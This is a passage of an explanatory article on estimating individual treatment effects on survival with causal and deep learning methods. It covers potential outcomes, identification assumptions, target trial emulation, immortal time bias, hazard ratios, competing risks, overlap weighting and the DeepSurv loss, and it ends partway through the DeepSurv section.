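# Causal deep learning for individual treatment effects on survival: validity and safety in medicine

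## What a treatment-specific survival model predicts

A treatment-specific survival model predicts how long a patient is likely to live, or to stay free of relapse, under each of two or more treatments. Researchers fit these models to the records of past patients, increasingly with deep neural networks, so that doctors can compare the predictions when they choose a treatment. For a hypothetical cancer patient who could have treatment A or B, the model uses her age, tumour stage and other recorded characteristics to compute a survival curve for each treatment. Each curve gives the probability that she is still alive at any given time after treatment starts. In this example, her predicted probability of being alive at five years is 70% with A and 62% with B.

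Much of this work concerns cancer. Cancer registries cover whole regions or countries but usually hold less detail about each patient than hospital records do. In *Personalized Treatment Recommendation System in Head and Neck Cancer Using Survival Analysis*, Fei, Liu and Balakrishnan (2026) fitted a small neural network to the records of 3,266 people treated in Toronto. They compared predicted risk under radiotherapy alone, radiotherapy with chemotherapy, and radiotherapy with a drug that blocks a growth-factor receptor. In *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction*, Biswas, Berrevoets and colleagues (2026) combined digitised slides of tumour tissue with clinical data in a model called CTX. They built and tested it on 11,135 patients with early breast cancer from ten countries. It predicts each patient's five-year risk of recurrence on hormone therapy alone and with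 chemotherapy added. In both datasets doctors chose the treatments rather than assigning them at random, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the two curves.

### Potential outcomes, survival curves and their summaries

$T_A$ is the time the patient would live if she received A, and $T_B$ is the time she would live if she received B. Statisticians call these times her potential outcomes. The difference $T_A - T_B$ is her individual treatment effect (ITE). Nobody observes it, because she receives only one of the two treatments.

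What data can reveal is an average. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average treatment effect among patients who share the same recorded characteristics. With $X$ for those characteristics,

$$\text{CATE}(x) = E[T_A - T_B \mid X = x].$$

Researchers often use "alive at five years" as the outcome instead of survival time. The CATE for patients like her is then 70% − 62%, or 8 percentage points.

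The curve is the survival function, $S_a(t \mid x) = P(T_a > t \mid X = x)$, where $a$ stands for A or B. The hazard is the rate at which deaths occur at time $t$ among patients still alive at $t$, so a high hazard makes the curve fall steeply. Estimating either one takes more than counting deaths, because follow-up often ends before the patient dies, which is called censoring. Voinot, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis*, illustrate censoring with a table of three patients: a treated patient who dies at time 200, an untreated patient who dies at time 100, and a treated patient whose follow-up ends at time 200. We observe one of the two potential survival times for each patient who dies, but for the censored patient we know only that survival time under treatment exceeds 200.

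Most patients outlive most studies, so analysts rarely know average survival over a whole lifetime. They use restricted mean survival time (RMST) instead: average survival time up to a fixed horizon $\tau$. For patients with characteristics $x$ it equals the area under the survival curve,

$$\text{RMST}_a(x) = E[\min(T_a, \tau) \mid X = x] = \int_0^{\tau} S_a(t \mid x)\,dt.$$

If the hazard stayed constant under each treatment, the example patient's five-year RMST would be 4.21 years under A and 3.97 years under B, a gain of a little under three months with A. But RMST also depends on when deaths occur within the five years. If A were an operation whose deaths all came in the first weeks, and the deaths under B all came just before the five-year mark, RMST would be about 3.5 years under A and nearly 5 under B. Patients would then live longer on average within those five years under B, although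 five-year survival would still be higher under A. A model can therefore recommend the better treatment only for a stated outcome and horizon.

Medical papers more often report a hazard ratio (HR), the ratio of two groups' event rates among those still event-free. If hazards are constant, the HR in the example is 0.75 in favour of A. Voinot and colleagues leave the HR out of their review of causal methods, and one of their reasons applies even to randomised trials. If A works, it keeps alive some frail patients who would have died early under B. By the third year, the survivors under A are frailer than those under B, so comparing their death rates mixes the drug's effect with this difference in frailty. RMST and five-year survival avoid the problem because they count everyone who started treatment.

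### Why a perfect average is not an individual effect

Suppose the model is exactly right: of all patients with her recorded characteristics, 70% would be alive at five years under A and 62% under B. Each of these patients belongs to one of four groups. Some would live under either treatment (share $b$), some would live under A and die under B ($s$, saved by A alone), some would die under A and live under B ($h$, harmed by A), and some would die under either ($d$). The two curves supply two equations:

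$$b + s = 0.70, \qquad b + h = 0.62.$$

Subtracting gives $s - h = 0.08$. Everyone harmed by A is among the 30% who die under A, so the harmed share $h$ lies between 0% and 30%, and $s$, which is eight points larger, lies between 8% and 38%. Both ends of each range are possible, as the table shows. The middle column is the case where a patient's outcome under one treatment carries no information about her outcome under the other.

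| Five-year fate | A harms nobody | Fates independent | Nobody dies under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive under either | 62% | 43.4% | 32% |
| Saved by A alone | 8% | 26.6% | 38% |
| Harmed by A | 0% | 18.6% | 30% |
| Dead under either | 30% | 11.4% | 0% |

Every column yields the same two survival figures, so no dataset can distinguish between them. Kallus (2022) proved the general result in *What's the Harm?*. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the survival probabilities under treatments A and B, the share of patients harmed by moving from B to A lies between $\max(0,\, p_B - p_A)$ and $\min(p_B,\, 1 - p_A)$, and even infinite data from a perfect randomised trial would not narrow this range. The upper end is medically implausible here. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows that an upper bound of this kind holds exactly only if nobody would die under both treatments or nobody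 would survive under both. Few oncologists would believe either, but that is a medical judgement that cannot be derived from the two survival curves.

Recording more patient characteristics can lower the maximum share of patients whom A could harm. Suppose a new tumour marker splits these patients into two equal groups. Survival is 95% under A and 90% under B in the first group, and 45% and 34% in the second. The overall averages are still 70% and 62%. A can harm at most 5% of the first group and 34% of the second, so the overall maximum falls from 30% to 19.5%.

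Some models are meant to estimate more than a CATE. In *Surv-IPTB*, Utkin, Kogan and Konstantinov (2026) try to estimate the probability that a specific patient lives longer with treatment than without it. They acknowledge that data do not determine how one patient's two survival times relate, and they assume the times are independent given the patient's recorded characteristics. The middle column rests on the same assumption, which probably overstates both the saved and the harmed share, because unrecorded fitness that helps a patient survive under A will usually help her survive under B as well.

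A conditional average treatment effect (CATE) can mislead about both the size and the sign of a patient's individual effect. In *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (2021), Vegetabile simulates an outcome in which each person's effect is $1 + x + z$, where $x is recorded and $z$ is not. Treatment choice depends on $z$ only through its link with $x$, so there is no hidden confounding. For one value of the correlation between $x$ and $z$, the CATE is exactly 1 for everybody, but the simulation's formulas imply that about 36% of people are worse off with treatment. Vegetabile also shows that a single randomised trial supports many different CATEs, depending on which characteristics the analyst uses. In his example, an analyst who uses only $x_1$ correctly finds an effect of $x_1^2 + 1$, and one who uses only $x_2$ correctly finds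 $3 - x_2^2$. For a patient with zero on both, the first analyst would report an effect of 1 and the second an effect of 3.

The medical literature often blurs the distinction between an ITE and a CATE. *Individualized treatment recommendations* (2025), on head and neck cancer, uses the term ITE for the difference between the outputs of two models, each trained on one treatment group, but that difference estimates a CATE. Biswas and colleagues are more careful. They describe two breast cancer patients with similar standard risk factors and predicted chemotherapy benefits of 0.71 and 4.41 percentage points. Both had chemotherapy. The patient with the smaller predicted benefit relapsed after about three years, and the other was still free of recurrence when her follow-up ended at about three and a half years. These outcomes fit the predictions, but nobody knows how either patient would have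 fared without chemotherapy, so the paper presents the cases as illustrations, not as evidence of accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether the unknown split should affect the choice of treatment. Someone who counts a death that A causes as worse than a death that A fails to prevent might prefer B, although A leaves eight more patients in every hundred alive. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud object that when the outcome is death, decision rules of this sort generally let more people die. Mueller and Pearl answered that a rational decision-maker should not exclude such counterfactual considerations. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply that both camps reach the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The two curves are enough for someone who only wants the most survivors,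 but they don't establish that A will save this patient.

### The assumptions that turn records into causal predictions

So far the two curves have been correct by stipulation. In practice researchers must get them from records that show each patient's survival under one treatment only. With $W$ for the treatment a patient actually received and $T$ for her actual survival time, the argument runs

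$$P(T_a > t \mid X) = P(T_a > t \mid X, W = a) = P(T > t \mid X, W = a).$$

The left side is the curve the patient needs, and the right side involves only real patients who received treatment $a$. Each step between them rests on assumptions. Curth, Lee and van der Schaar (2021) list these formally for survival data in *SurvITE* and call the ones the CATE relies on untestable. They are untestable as a set, though parts of the set can be checked against data.

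Consistency means that a patient who received A lived exactly as long as she would have lived under A as the model defines it. It fails when one label covers several treatments. In a lung cancer study based on health records, *Targeted learning of heterogeneous treatment effect curves* (2026) advises analysts to ask whether differences in dose or adherence could change survival times. Records can show how much doses varied but cannot prove that the versions grouped under one label are equivalent.

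No interference means that one patient's treatment does not change another patient's outcome. This assumption is easy to accept for most cancer drugs, but it is doubtful for vaccines or when patients compete for intensive-care beds. Researchers cannot properly test it with ordinary patient records, because these seldom show which patients affected one another.

No hidden confounding means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how long they would live on any given treatment. The assumption fails if something missing from the records influenced both treatment choice and outcome, for example if doctors gave A to patients who looked robust but robustness was not recorded. Fei and colleagues left out the tumour's HPV status (whether a common virus is present in it) because it was missing for 48.7% of patients, and they name frailty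 and organ function among the influences on treatment that their variables do not fully capture. Researchers cannot test the assumption from their data, because the evidence against it would lie in the missing variable. In Vegetabile's simulation, letting the unrecorded $z$ influence treatment choice raised the mean squared error of the estimated CATE from about 0.02 to 5.7, even though he fitted the correct form of model. Sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but it cannot rule one out.

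Overlap is the condition that every kind of patient had a real chance of receiving each treatment. Analysts can use data to assess it by estimating the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics receives the treatment, and looking for values near 0 or 1, which suggest poor overlap. In the Toronto data, only 72 of the 3,266 patients had received the receptor-blocking drug, and their average age was 70, compared with 56 for those given chemotherapy. The network still recommended the drug more often than radiotherapy alone, which 1,792 patients had received. For a 50-year-old man, such a recommendation rests mostly on extrapolation. Fei and colleagues warn that the small group makes these predictions less reliable and that none of the outputs are causal effects.

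Researchers can also use the propensity score to correct for differences between treatment groups. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment he or she received. If 80 of 100 similar patients received A and 20 received B, each A patient counts as 1.25 patients and each B patient as 5, so each group represents all 100. Voinot and colleagues show how to use such weights in the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve from censored data. At each time of death, the estimator multiplies the curve by the share of patients still in follow-up who survive that time, and the weighted version calculates this share from weighted counts. In the data on which Biswas and colleagues tested CTX, weighting cut the average standardised difference between patients with and without chemotherapy from 0.376 to 0.125. Weighting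 balances only recorded characteristics. Poor overlap can also be a problem, because a patient whose treatment had a probability of 1% counts as 100 patients.

The last assumption concerns censoring. Patients who leave follow-up must have the same prospects as patients who stay, given their treatment and what the records contain. *A Causal Framework for Quantile Residual Lifetime* (2026) notes that this is weaker than what the plain Kaplan–Meier curve needs, since dropout may depend on recorded characteristics. Suppose 100 patients like the one in the example start A and ten leave soon afterwards. Of the other 90, 63 are alive at five years, which gives the 70%. If the ten left because they were dying, the true figure is 63%; if all ten survived, it is 73%. Analysts cannot tell from the data which happened. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis*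 (2025) therefore replaces the single estimate with a range, based on a stated maximum for how long patients could be expected to live after dropping out. Analysts can, however, check whether follow-up lasts long enough. If nobody on B was followed beyond year four, the records contain no information about five-year survival under B, and analysts need to use a shorter horizon.

### Why a good survival forecast can be a poor guide to treatment

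A model can forecast survival well and still get the effect of treatment backwards. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people. The model gives a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, but 8% if only the medication entry is changed to "no". The drugs are very unlikely to be the cause of the difference. People who take them have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no variable for that history. The 11% may be an accurate forecast for such women who are on medication, but it would be dangerous to treat the comparison with 8% as a reason to stop taking it.

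Leaving treatment out of the model does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues also describe an algorithm for hospital patients with pneumonia, which its developers hoped would identify low-risk patients who could safely be treated at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that had kept their risk low.

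Errors in predicted treatment effects barely change the C-index, the usual measure of a survival forecast. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients differ mostly in prognosis. In the Toronto data, adding tumour stage raised the C-index from 0.654 to 0.688, and the full model with treatment reached only 0.695, so a network could get every treatment effect in that dataset wrong and still score almost as well.

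Correcting a model's treatment effect may make its predictions less accurate. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, report that in models fitted purely for prediction, the coefficient for blood-pressure drugs commonly has the opposite sign to the drugs' causal effect. Fixing the coefficient at its causal value reduces accuracy because the wrong coefficient was acting as a proxy for the history of illness missing from the records.

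## Defining the comparison and checking the records

The blood-pressure coefficient was misleading because the data lacked medical history. Analysts also introduce bias when they decide which patients to include, how to sort them into treatment groups and when to start counting survival. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 studies of drug treatments in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias of this kind. A larger network doesn't remove the bias, because it is already in the data the network learns from.

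The usual safeguard is to write down a target trial, the randomised trial that would answer the question, and then build the dataset to imitate it. The trial is hypothetical, but the records must contain the data needed to imitate it. For example, if hospitals never stored a test result, eligibility cannot depend on it.

### Writing the target trial protocol

The table sketches a protocol for a hypothetical study of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery.

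| Part of the protocol | Target trial | Imitation in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults after a first operation for stage III colon cancer, no earlier chemotherapy | Diagnosis and procedure codes up to the day of surgery; no chemotherapy code in the year before |
| Treatment strategies | Start chemotherapy within 12 weeks of surgery, or have none | First infusion or prescription on record |
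| Assignment | At random, known to patient and doctor | By treatment received, with adjustment for characteristics recorded before surgery |
| Time zero | Day of random assignment, straight after surgery | Day of surgery |
| Outcome and horizon | Death from any cause within five years | Date of death from a national register |
| Effect measure | Difference in five-year survival and in five-year RMST | The same |

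Eligibility must depend only on what doctors knew at time zero, when eligibility, treatment choice and the start of follow-up should coincide. Hansford and colleagues describe a knee replacement study that included only patients who supplied follow-up data a year after surgery. This rule biased the comparison if the type of operation affected who replied and lasting pain affected both who replied and their outcomes.

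Including people who were already on a treatment before follow-up began causes a related problem. An early study of hormone therapy after menopause found less coronary heart disease among users than non-users, but a later randomised trial found that the therapy increased it. Many users in the early study had taken the therapy for years, and women whom it had harmed early on were less likely to be in the study. When other researchers used the early study's data to compare women who started therapy with women who did not, they found a raised risk similar to the trial's. The one-year look-back in the table is meant to exclude people already on treatment.

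Treatment strategies need enough detail for a doctor to carry them out, including dose, permitted delay and acceptable reasons for stopping. The analyst must also choose between the effect of starting a treatment, whatever happens afterwards, and the effect of keeping to it as planned. A doctor who consults a model before the first infusion can decide only whether to start, so the effect of starting is usually the more natural target. However, that effect depends on how often past patients stopped early. Estimating the effect of full adherence also requires adjusting for the reasons patients stopped.

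Comparing two active drugs is often less prone to bias than comparing a drug with no treatment. Untreated patients may be too ill for any treatment or too well to need one, whereas candidates for either drug tend to be more alike.

### What the TARGET statement requires

A 2023 review, *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, covered 200 target trial studies and found that many left out information readers need to assess them. In September 2025 JAMA and the BMJ published a reporting standard, the TARGET statement. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues developed its 21 items through a literature review, a survey of 18 experts, a three-day meeting and a pilot with 108 people, as they describe in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*.

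Authors who follow TARGET describe the protocol of the trial they would have run and then what they did with the records, so that readers can compare the two part by part. For each strategy, they report how many patients they placed in it, how long follow-up lasted, why it ended and how much data was missing. They give absolute risks over time for survival outcomes, and report both absolute and relative effects where both apply. They state every assumption, justify the variables they adjusted for, and report their sensitivity analyses. Cashin and colleagues advise against phrases such as "emulated trial", because readers may think the study was randomised.

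Meeting all 21 items does not make a study sound, because Cashin and colleagues designed TARGET for transparent reporting, not for rating bias. It covers studies that estimate the effects of treatment strategies and has no items on models that advise individual patients. Developers of such models should also report, at a minimum, how many patients received each treatment in every subgroup for which the model gives advice. Journals have started to require the standard. In *Raising the bar for causal inference*, Lumbard (2025) announced that PLOS Medicine asks new submissions of this type to follow it.

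### Immortal time bias

Suppose surgeons operate on 1,000 patients and 100 of them die before follow-on therapy could start. Half of the other 900 receive the therapy, which is useless. In each half, 40% die within five years of surgery, or 180 patients out of 450. An analyst who starts the clock at surgery and sorts patients by whether they ever had the therapy finds

$$\text{treated: } \frac{180}{450} = 40\%, \qquad \text{untreated: } \frac{180 + 100}{450 + 100} = 50.9\%.$$

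The therapy seems to prevent almost 11 deaths per hundred patients. The whole difference comes from the 100 early deaths, which the analyst counted against the untreated group although no one had yet decided whether to treat those patients. Nobody in the treated group could have died in that period, because a patient who died then would have been counted as untreated. Epidemiologists call this period of follow-up immortal time. In *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) use the example of whether a Nobel Prize prolongs life, where winners have to live long enough to receive the prize.

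The bias grows as the therapy becomes more common. If 90% of the 900 had received it, the untreated group would consist of the 100 patients who died early and 90 others, and its death rate would be 71.6%.

A model that predicts effects for different kinds of patient will also find false differences in effect between them. Suppose the original 1,000 patients consist of 500 robust patients, of whom 10 die early, and 500 frail patients, of whom 90 die early, with everything else unchanged. The useless therapy now appears to lower mortality by 2.4 percentage points in the robust group and 18.3 points in the frail group. A network trained on these data would recommend the therapy more strongly to the frail patients.

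A landmark analysis is the simplest repair. The analyst chooses a time by which treatment should have begun, such as 12 weeks after surgery, and leaves out everyone who died before then. The analyst then groups the remaining patients by the treatment they had received by week 12 and starts follow-up at that point. In the example, this leaves 450 patients in each group, and 40% of each group die. The result applies to patients who are alive at 12 weeks, so it suits a decision made at that time. The analysis can mislead if some patients start treatment earlier. It leaves out a patient who begins therapy in week 4 and dies of its side effects in week 8, which makes the therapy look safer than it is.

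Cloning keeps time zero at surgery. Hansford and colleagues describe the method in three steps, which work as follows in the example:

1. The analyst copies every patient into both arms, "start therapy by week 12" and "no therapy". The 100 early deaths are compatible with either strategy and count in both arms.
2. The analyst censors a copy when the patient departs from its strategy. In the therapy arm, the 450 copies of untreated patients leave at week 12. In the other arm, the 450 copies of treated patients leave when therapy starts.
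3. The analyst weights the remaining copies to represent those that left. Here 450 stand for 900, so each counts twice.

Each arm then has $100 + 2 \times 180 = 460$ deaths out of 1,000, so mortality is 46% under both strategies and the false benefit disappears.

A weight of 2 for everyone works only because therapy in this example was unrelated to prognosis. Suppose instead that the 900 are 450 fit patients, 20% of whom die, and 450 frail patients, 60% of whom die. Doctors give the useless therapy to 80% of the fit and 20% of the frail. A plain landmark analysis would find mortality of 28% among the treated and 52% among the untreated. Giving each fit treated patient a weight of 1.25 and each frail treated patient a weight of 5 makes the weighted mortality among the treated 40%. Among the untreated, weights of 5 for the fit and 1.25 for the frail also give 40%.

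Immortal time has reversed the findings of real studies. Hansford and colleagues report a reanalysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the naive design gave an HR of 0.56, a large apparent benefit. A design that imitated the relevant trial gave 1.12, compatible with the trial's result. In colon cancer, a naive analysis suggested that a shorter course of chemotherapy more than tripled the death rate (HR 3.33). Cloning and weighting gave 0.96, the same as the randomised trial, although the confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14.

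Another approach is to imitate a series of trials, one starting each week or month. Each trial compares eligible patients who start treatment in that period with those who do not, and the analyst pools the results. An earlier study, which classified people by how long they eventually took statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), found that long-term users had less than a quarter of the odds of lung cancer. A series of imitated trials gave an HR of 1.02 for cancer among people who started statins.

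### Choosing an effect measure

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's 2010 commentary, "The Hazards of Hazard Ratios", made the selection problem in the HR widely known. His example was the randomised trial of hormone therapy. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the trial's HR for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year but about 0.70 after six years, as if the therapy had become protective. Hernán attributed the fall to this selection, because early harm to susceptible women may have left less susceptible women on the therapy.

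In *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) illustrate the mechanism with a hypothetical trial. Half the patients carry an unknown genetic risk factor that multiplies their hazard by five, and the treatment halves every patient's hazard. At time 5, carriers make up 27% of survivors in the treatment group and 12% in the control group. The hazards they specify give an HR of about 0.70 among survivors at that point, although the treatment still halves each patient's hazard.

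Abrahamowicz and colleagues accept the mechanism but dispute the size of its effect. In their simulations, an unmeasured factor that raised the hazard up to fivefold biased the overall log HR by less than 20%. In simulated trials similar to the hormone study in size and number of events, with an unmeasured yes-or-no factor that raised the hazard 25-fold, only one of 6,000 had an overall HR as low as the real trial's 1.24. They suggest that women stopping the therapy, as 42% did, explains more of the decline, and that the harm may also have weakened over time.

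Their reply weakens Hernán's example more than his general point. The bias in their simulations was small when few participants had events, as in the hormone trial, but many cancer studies record far more deaths. Bartlett and colleagues take a middle position. They consider the HR a causal measure for a population, since it compares death rates among those who would survive under each treatment, but they reject it as the factor by which treatment changes one patient's own hazard.

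A treatment recommender has a stronger reason to avoid the HR as its main output, because the same HR can correspond to different absolute benefits. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical breast cancer treatment with an HR of 0.5 in two groups of patients. The treatment raises five-year disease-free survival by 5.8 percentage points in patients without other illnesses and by 14.9 points in patients with them. Patients weighing side effects against benefit might reasonably decide differently in the two groups. The paper also shows that the HR for a whole population can fall outside the range of its subgroup HRs, even in a randomised trial. A model's adjusted HR may therefore differ from a trial's unadjusted HR even when both are correct.

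Differences in survival and RMST avoid these problems, but a badly chosen horizon can hide a benefit. In a lung cancer trial that Abrahamowicz and colleagues reanalysed, the immunotherapy nivolumab had a slightly higher hazard than chemotherapy in the first months. Its benefit appeared only after about six months, so a six-month horizon would have missed it. Analysts should therefore fix the horizon before they see the results and also show the full curves. They can still use a network that predicts hazards internally, provided they convert its output to survival curves and don't force the HR to stay constant over time.

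### Competing causes of death

A patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer have a cancer relapse. Statisticians call such a death a competing event. Many survival models treat it as censoring, as though the patient had moved away and might still relapse.

Suppose 100 elderly patients have cancer surgery. Forty die of heart disease within two years, before any cancer has returned, and the cancer later returns in 30 of the other 60. The actual risk of relapse is 30%. An analysis that censors the heart deaths gives 50%, which is meant to be the risk if nobody died of heart disease. That figure is right only if the 40 would have relapsed at the same rate as comparable patients who stayed alive. If a drug lowers relapse among the 60 from 50% to 40%, the censored analysis shows a benefit of 10 percentage points, but only six fewer of the 100 patients relapse. A model built this way will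 overstate benefit most for old and ill patients.

Counting actual relapses has a different drawback. Imagine a drug that has no effect on relapse but whose side effects kill 20 of 100 patients in the first weeks. If half of the remaining 80 relapse, the group has 40 relapses instead of the 50 expected without the drug, so the drug appears to prevent ten. It is therefore safer for a model that recommends treatment to use death from any cause as its outcome, or relapse or death, whichever comes first. If the cause matters, the analyst can report the actual risk of each type of event side by side. If the risks of death from each cause add up to more than the total risk of death, that is a sign that the study has mishandled competing events. Cashin and colleagues ask authors to state how they defined competing events and how they accounted for them in the effect estimate.

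### Overlap, weights and trimming

Overlap can look adequate across a whole dataset but fail in one subgroup. Suppose 1,000 patients received A and 1,000 received B, but only two of the 100 patients over 80 received A. With IPW, each of those two patients counts as 50, so one death changes estimated survival under A in this age group by 50 percentage points. Analysts should count patients and deaths under each treatment within every clinically important subgroup, and compare propensity scores within those subgroups as well as overall.

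The weights give another warning. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision, where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. Large differences in recorded characteristics that remain after weighting are also a bad sign, and they often mean that the propensity model is wrong.

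If doctors never give A to a certain kind of patient, for example because of kidney failure, collecting more data will not help, and the target trial should exclude those patients. If they give it rarely, the analyst can use trimming, capping or overlap weighting. Trimming removes patients with extreme propensity scores, for instance below 5% or above 95%. Capping keeps them but limits their weights, which makes the estimate more stable but restores some of the original imbalance. Overlap weighting gives the most influence to patients who had a realistic chance of receiving either treatment. Trimming and overlap weighting change the population to which an average effect applies, so the analyst should describe the patients who remain. If a model is fitted after trimming, the software should be set to withhold predictions for patients like those removed, because it will otherwise produce a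 reliable-looking curve for them too.

Some researchers, including Vollenweider, Schürch and colleagues (2024), think the field worries too much about overlap. In *Learning Personalized Treatment Decisions in Precision Medicine*, they point out that overlap almost never holds strictly when records contain more measurements than patients, as with gene activity data. They took measured responses to different interventions from laboratory experiments on cell lines and simulated various ways of choosing the treatment. Predictions suffered little when the choice depended on characteristics unrelated to the outcome. This supports leaving out variables that affect only the choice of treatment, such as the day of the week of a patient's appointment. The result is less reassuring for cancer care, where age, stage and general health influence both treatment and survival.

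### Variables measured late, wrongly or not at all

Records often contain variables measured after treatment began, such as tumour shrinkage, side effects or the number of cycles completed. These variables improve survival forecasts but distort estimates of treatment effects. If a drug prolongs life only by shrinking tumours, a model that includes shrinkage will estimate that the drug has no effect. Comparing patients with the same shrinkage also introduces selection bias, because those whose tumours shrank without the drug probably had milder disease. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins show in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that this error and prognosis-related dropout share the same causal structure. The analyst should check each variable's date and use the last value recorded before time zero. Tumour stage needs particular care when some patients had drugs before surgery, since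 the drugs may have changed the stage that the surgeon found.

Records may misstate which treatment a patient received, often because the patient had it at another hospital. Suppose 500 patients receive A and 500 receive B, with true five-year survival of 70% and 62%. If the records list a random 100 of the A patients under B, the apparent difference shrinks from 8 points to 6.7. Errors related to survival are worse. If A is recorded only when the hospital sends a bill, and 20 of the A patients die before then and are listed under B, the apparent difference grows to 13.3 points, even though only 4% of the A group is misclassified. Warning signs include treatment rates that vary implausibly between hospitals and very few recorded deaths soon after treatment starts. Analysts can combine billing, pharmacy and hospital data, check a sample against the full medical notes, or restrict the study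 to hospitals with reliable records.

The first check on missing data is whether the share missing differs between treatments or between patients who lived and died. Dropping every patient with a missing value is simple, but the remaining patients may be unrepresentative. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. It assumes that, given everything else in the records, whether a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. That assumption may fail if doctors order a test only for patients who look unwell. If a strong predictor of survival is missing for nearly everyone, imputation cannot recover it, and the result is hidden confounding. The analyst also has to plan for values that are missing when the model is used. An imputation method that relies on survival time can help to fit the model, but a new patient's survival time is not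 yet known.

### Dropout related to prognosis

Dropout is a concern when its rate differs between treatments, or when patients tend to drop out soon after their condition worsens. A review cited in the 2025 paper *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* found dropout rates as high as 53% in studies of colorectal cancer and 43% in non-small-cell lung cancer. If the records contain the reasons for dropout, the analyst can give more weight to similar patients who stayed. If they don't, the analyst can report a range of possible effects, as the paper proposes, because a single number would overstate the certainty of the estimate.

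At the low end of the range for each treatment, every patient who dropped out died immediately, so mean survival equals mean observed follow-up. At the high end, they lived for a further period $\gamma$ on average, the longest that the analyst considers plausible. If $\xi$ is the share of patients who dropped out, the range for one treatment has width $\xi\gamma$, and the range for the CATE has width

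$$\xi_A\gamma_A + \xi_B\gamma_B.$$

Suppose mean observed follow-up in an advanced cancer is 14 months under A and 12 under B, 20% drop out of each group, and $\gamma$ is five months. Mean survival is then 14 to 15 months under A and 12 to 13 under B, so A prolongs life by one to three months on average. If half the B patients had dropped out, the range for the effect would be −0.5 to 3 months, and the data would no longer show which treatment is better.

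These ranges do not include sampling error, and the main version of the method assumes no hidden confounding. Choosing $\gamma$ requires medical judgement. For some advanced lung cancers the paper suggests three months, based on trials in which patients typically lived no more than two to five months after dropping out. A limit that short would make no sense in early breast cancer. The formula also counts patients who are still alive when the study closes as censored, just like those lost to follow-up, so the range soon becomes too wide to use when there are few deaths. Replacing survival time with survival up to a fixed horizon helps, because then only patients lost before the horizon add to the width.

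Dropout can also make it unclear which of two models predicts better. The integrated Brier score is the squared gap between predicted survival and what happened, averaged over patients and follow-up time. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, calculated how much this score could vary if dropout depended on prognosis in any way. They compared models on three datasets, and the usual ranking held only in the mortgage repayment data, which had little censoring. In medical studies, linking patients to a national death register reduces uncertainty about both treatment effects and model accuracy, because most people who leave a hospital's follow-up still appear in the register when they die.

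## Choosing a learning method

Once the dataset imitates a target trial, the analyst needs a model to estimate the CATE from it. The choice of model affects which patients are recommended a treatment. Schrod, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *BITES*, trained seven models on the same 1,545 breast cancer patients from a Rotterdam tumour bank and applied them to 686 patients in a German trial. One model recommended adding hormone therapy for 75.8% of the German patients, and two recommended it for all of them.

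All the methods below rely on the earlier assumptions, including no hidden confounding. They differ in how much of the model the treatments share, what shapes the survival curves can take, and how they handle censoring.

### DeepSurv: one Cox network with treatment as an input

The Cox model writes the hazard of a patient with characteristics $x$ on treatment $a$ as

$$\lambda(t \mid x, a) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{h(x,a)}.$$

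The baseline hazard $\lambda_0(t)$ is the same for everybody, and $h$ raises or lowers it by a constant factor. In the classic version $h$ is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics and treatment. It gives every patient the same HR, and so the same recommendation, unless the analyst adds terms that let the effect vary. Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2018), in *DeepSurv*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can find such variation itself. They train it to minimise

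$$-\frac{1}{N_E}\sum_{i:\,E_i=1}\Big[h(x_i,a_i) - \log\!\!\sum_{j:\,T_j \ge T_i}\!\! e^{h(x_j,a_j)}\Big] + \text{a penalty on large weights},$$

where $E_i = 1$ marks the $N_E$ patients who died and $T_i$ is the length of patient $i$'s follow-up. At each death, the loss compares the patient who died with everyone still in follow-up. Suppose three patients remain and their values of $e^h$ are 2, 1 and 1. If the first one dies, the model had given that outcome a probability of 2/4, which adds $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ to the loss. With a value of 6 instead of 2, the probability would have been 6/8 and the addition only 0.29. Censored patients count in the comparisons until they leave.

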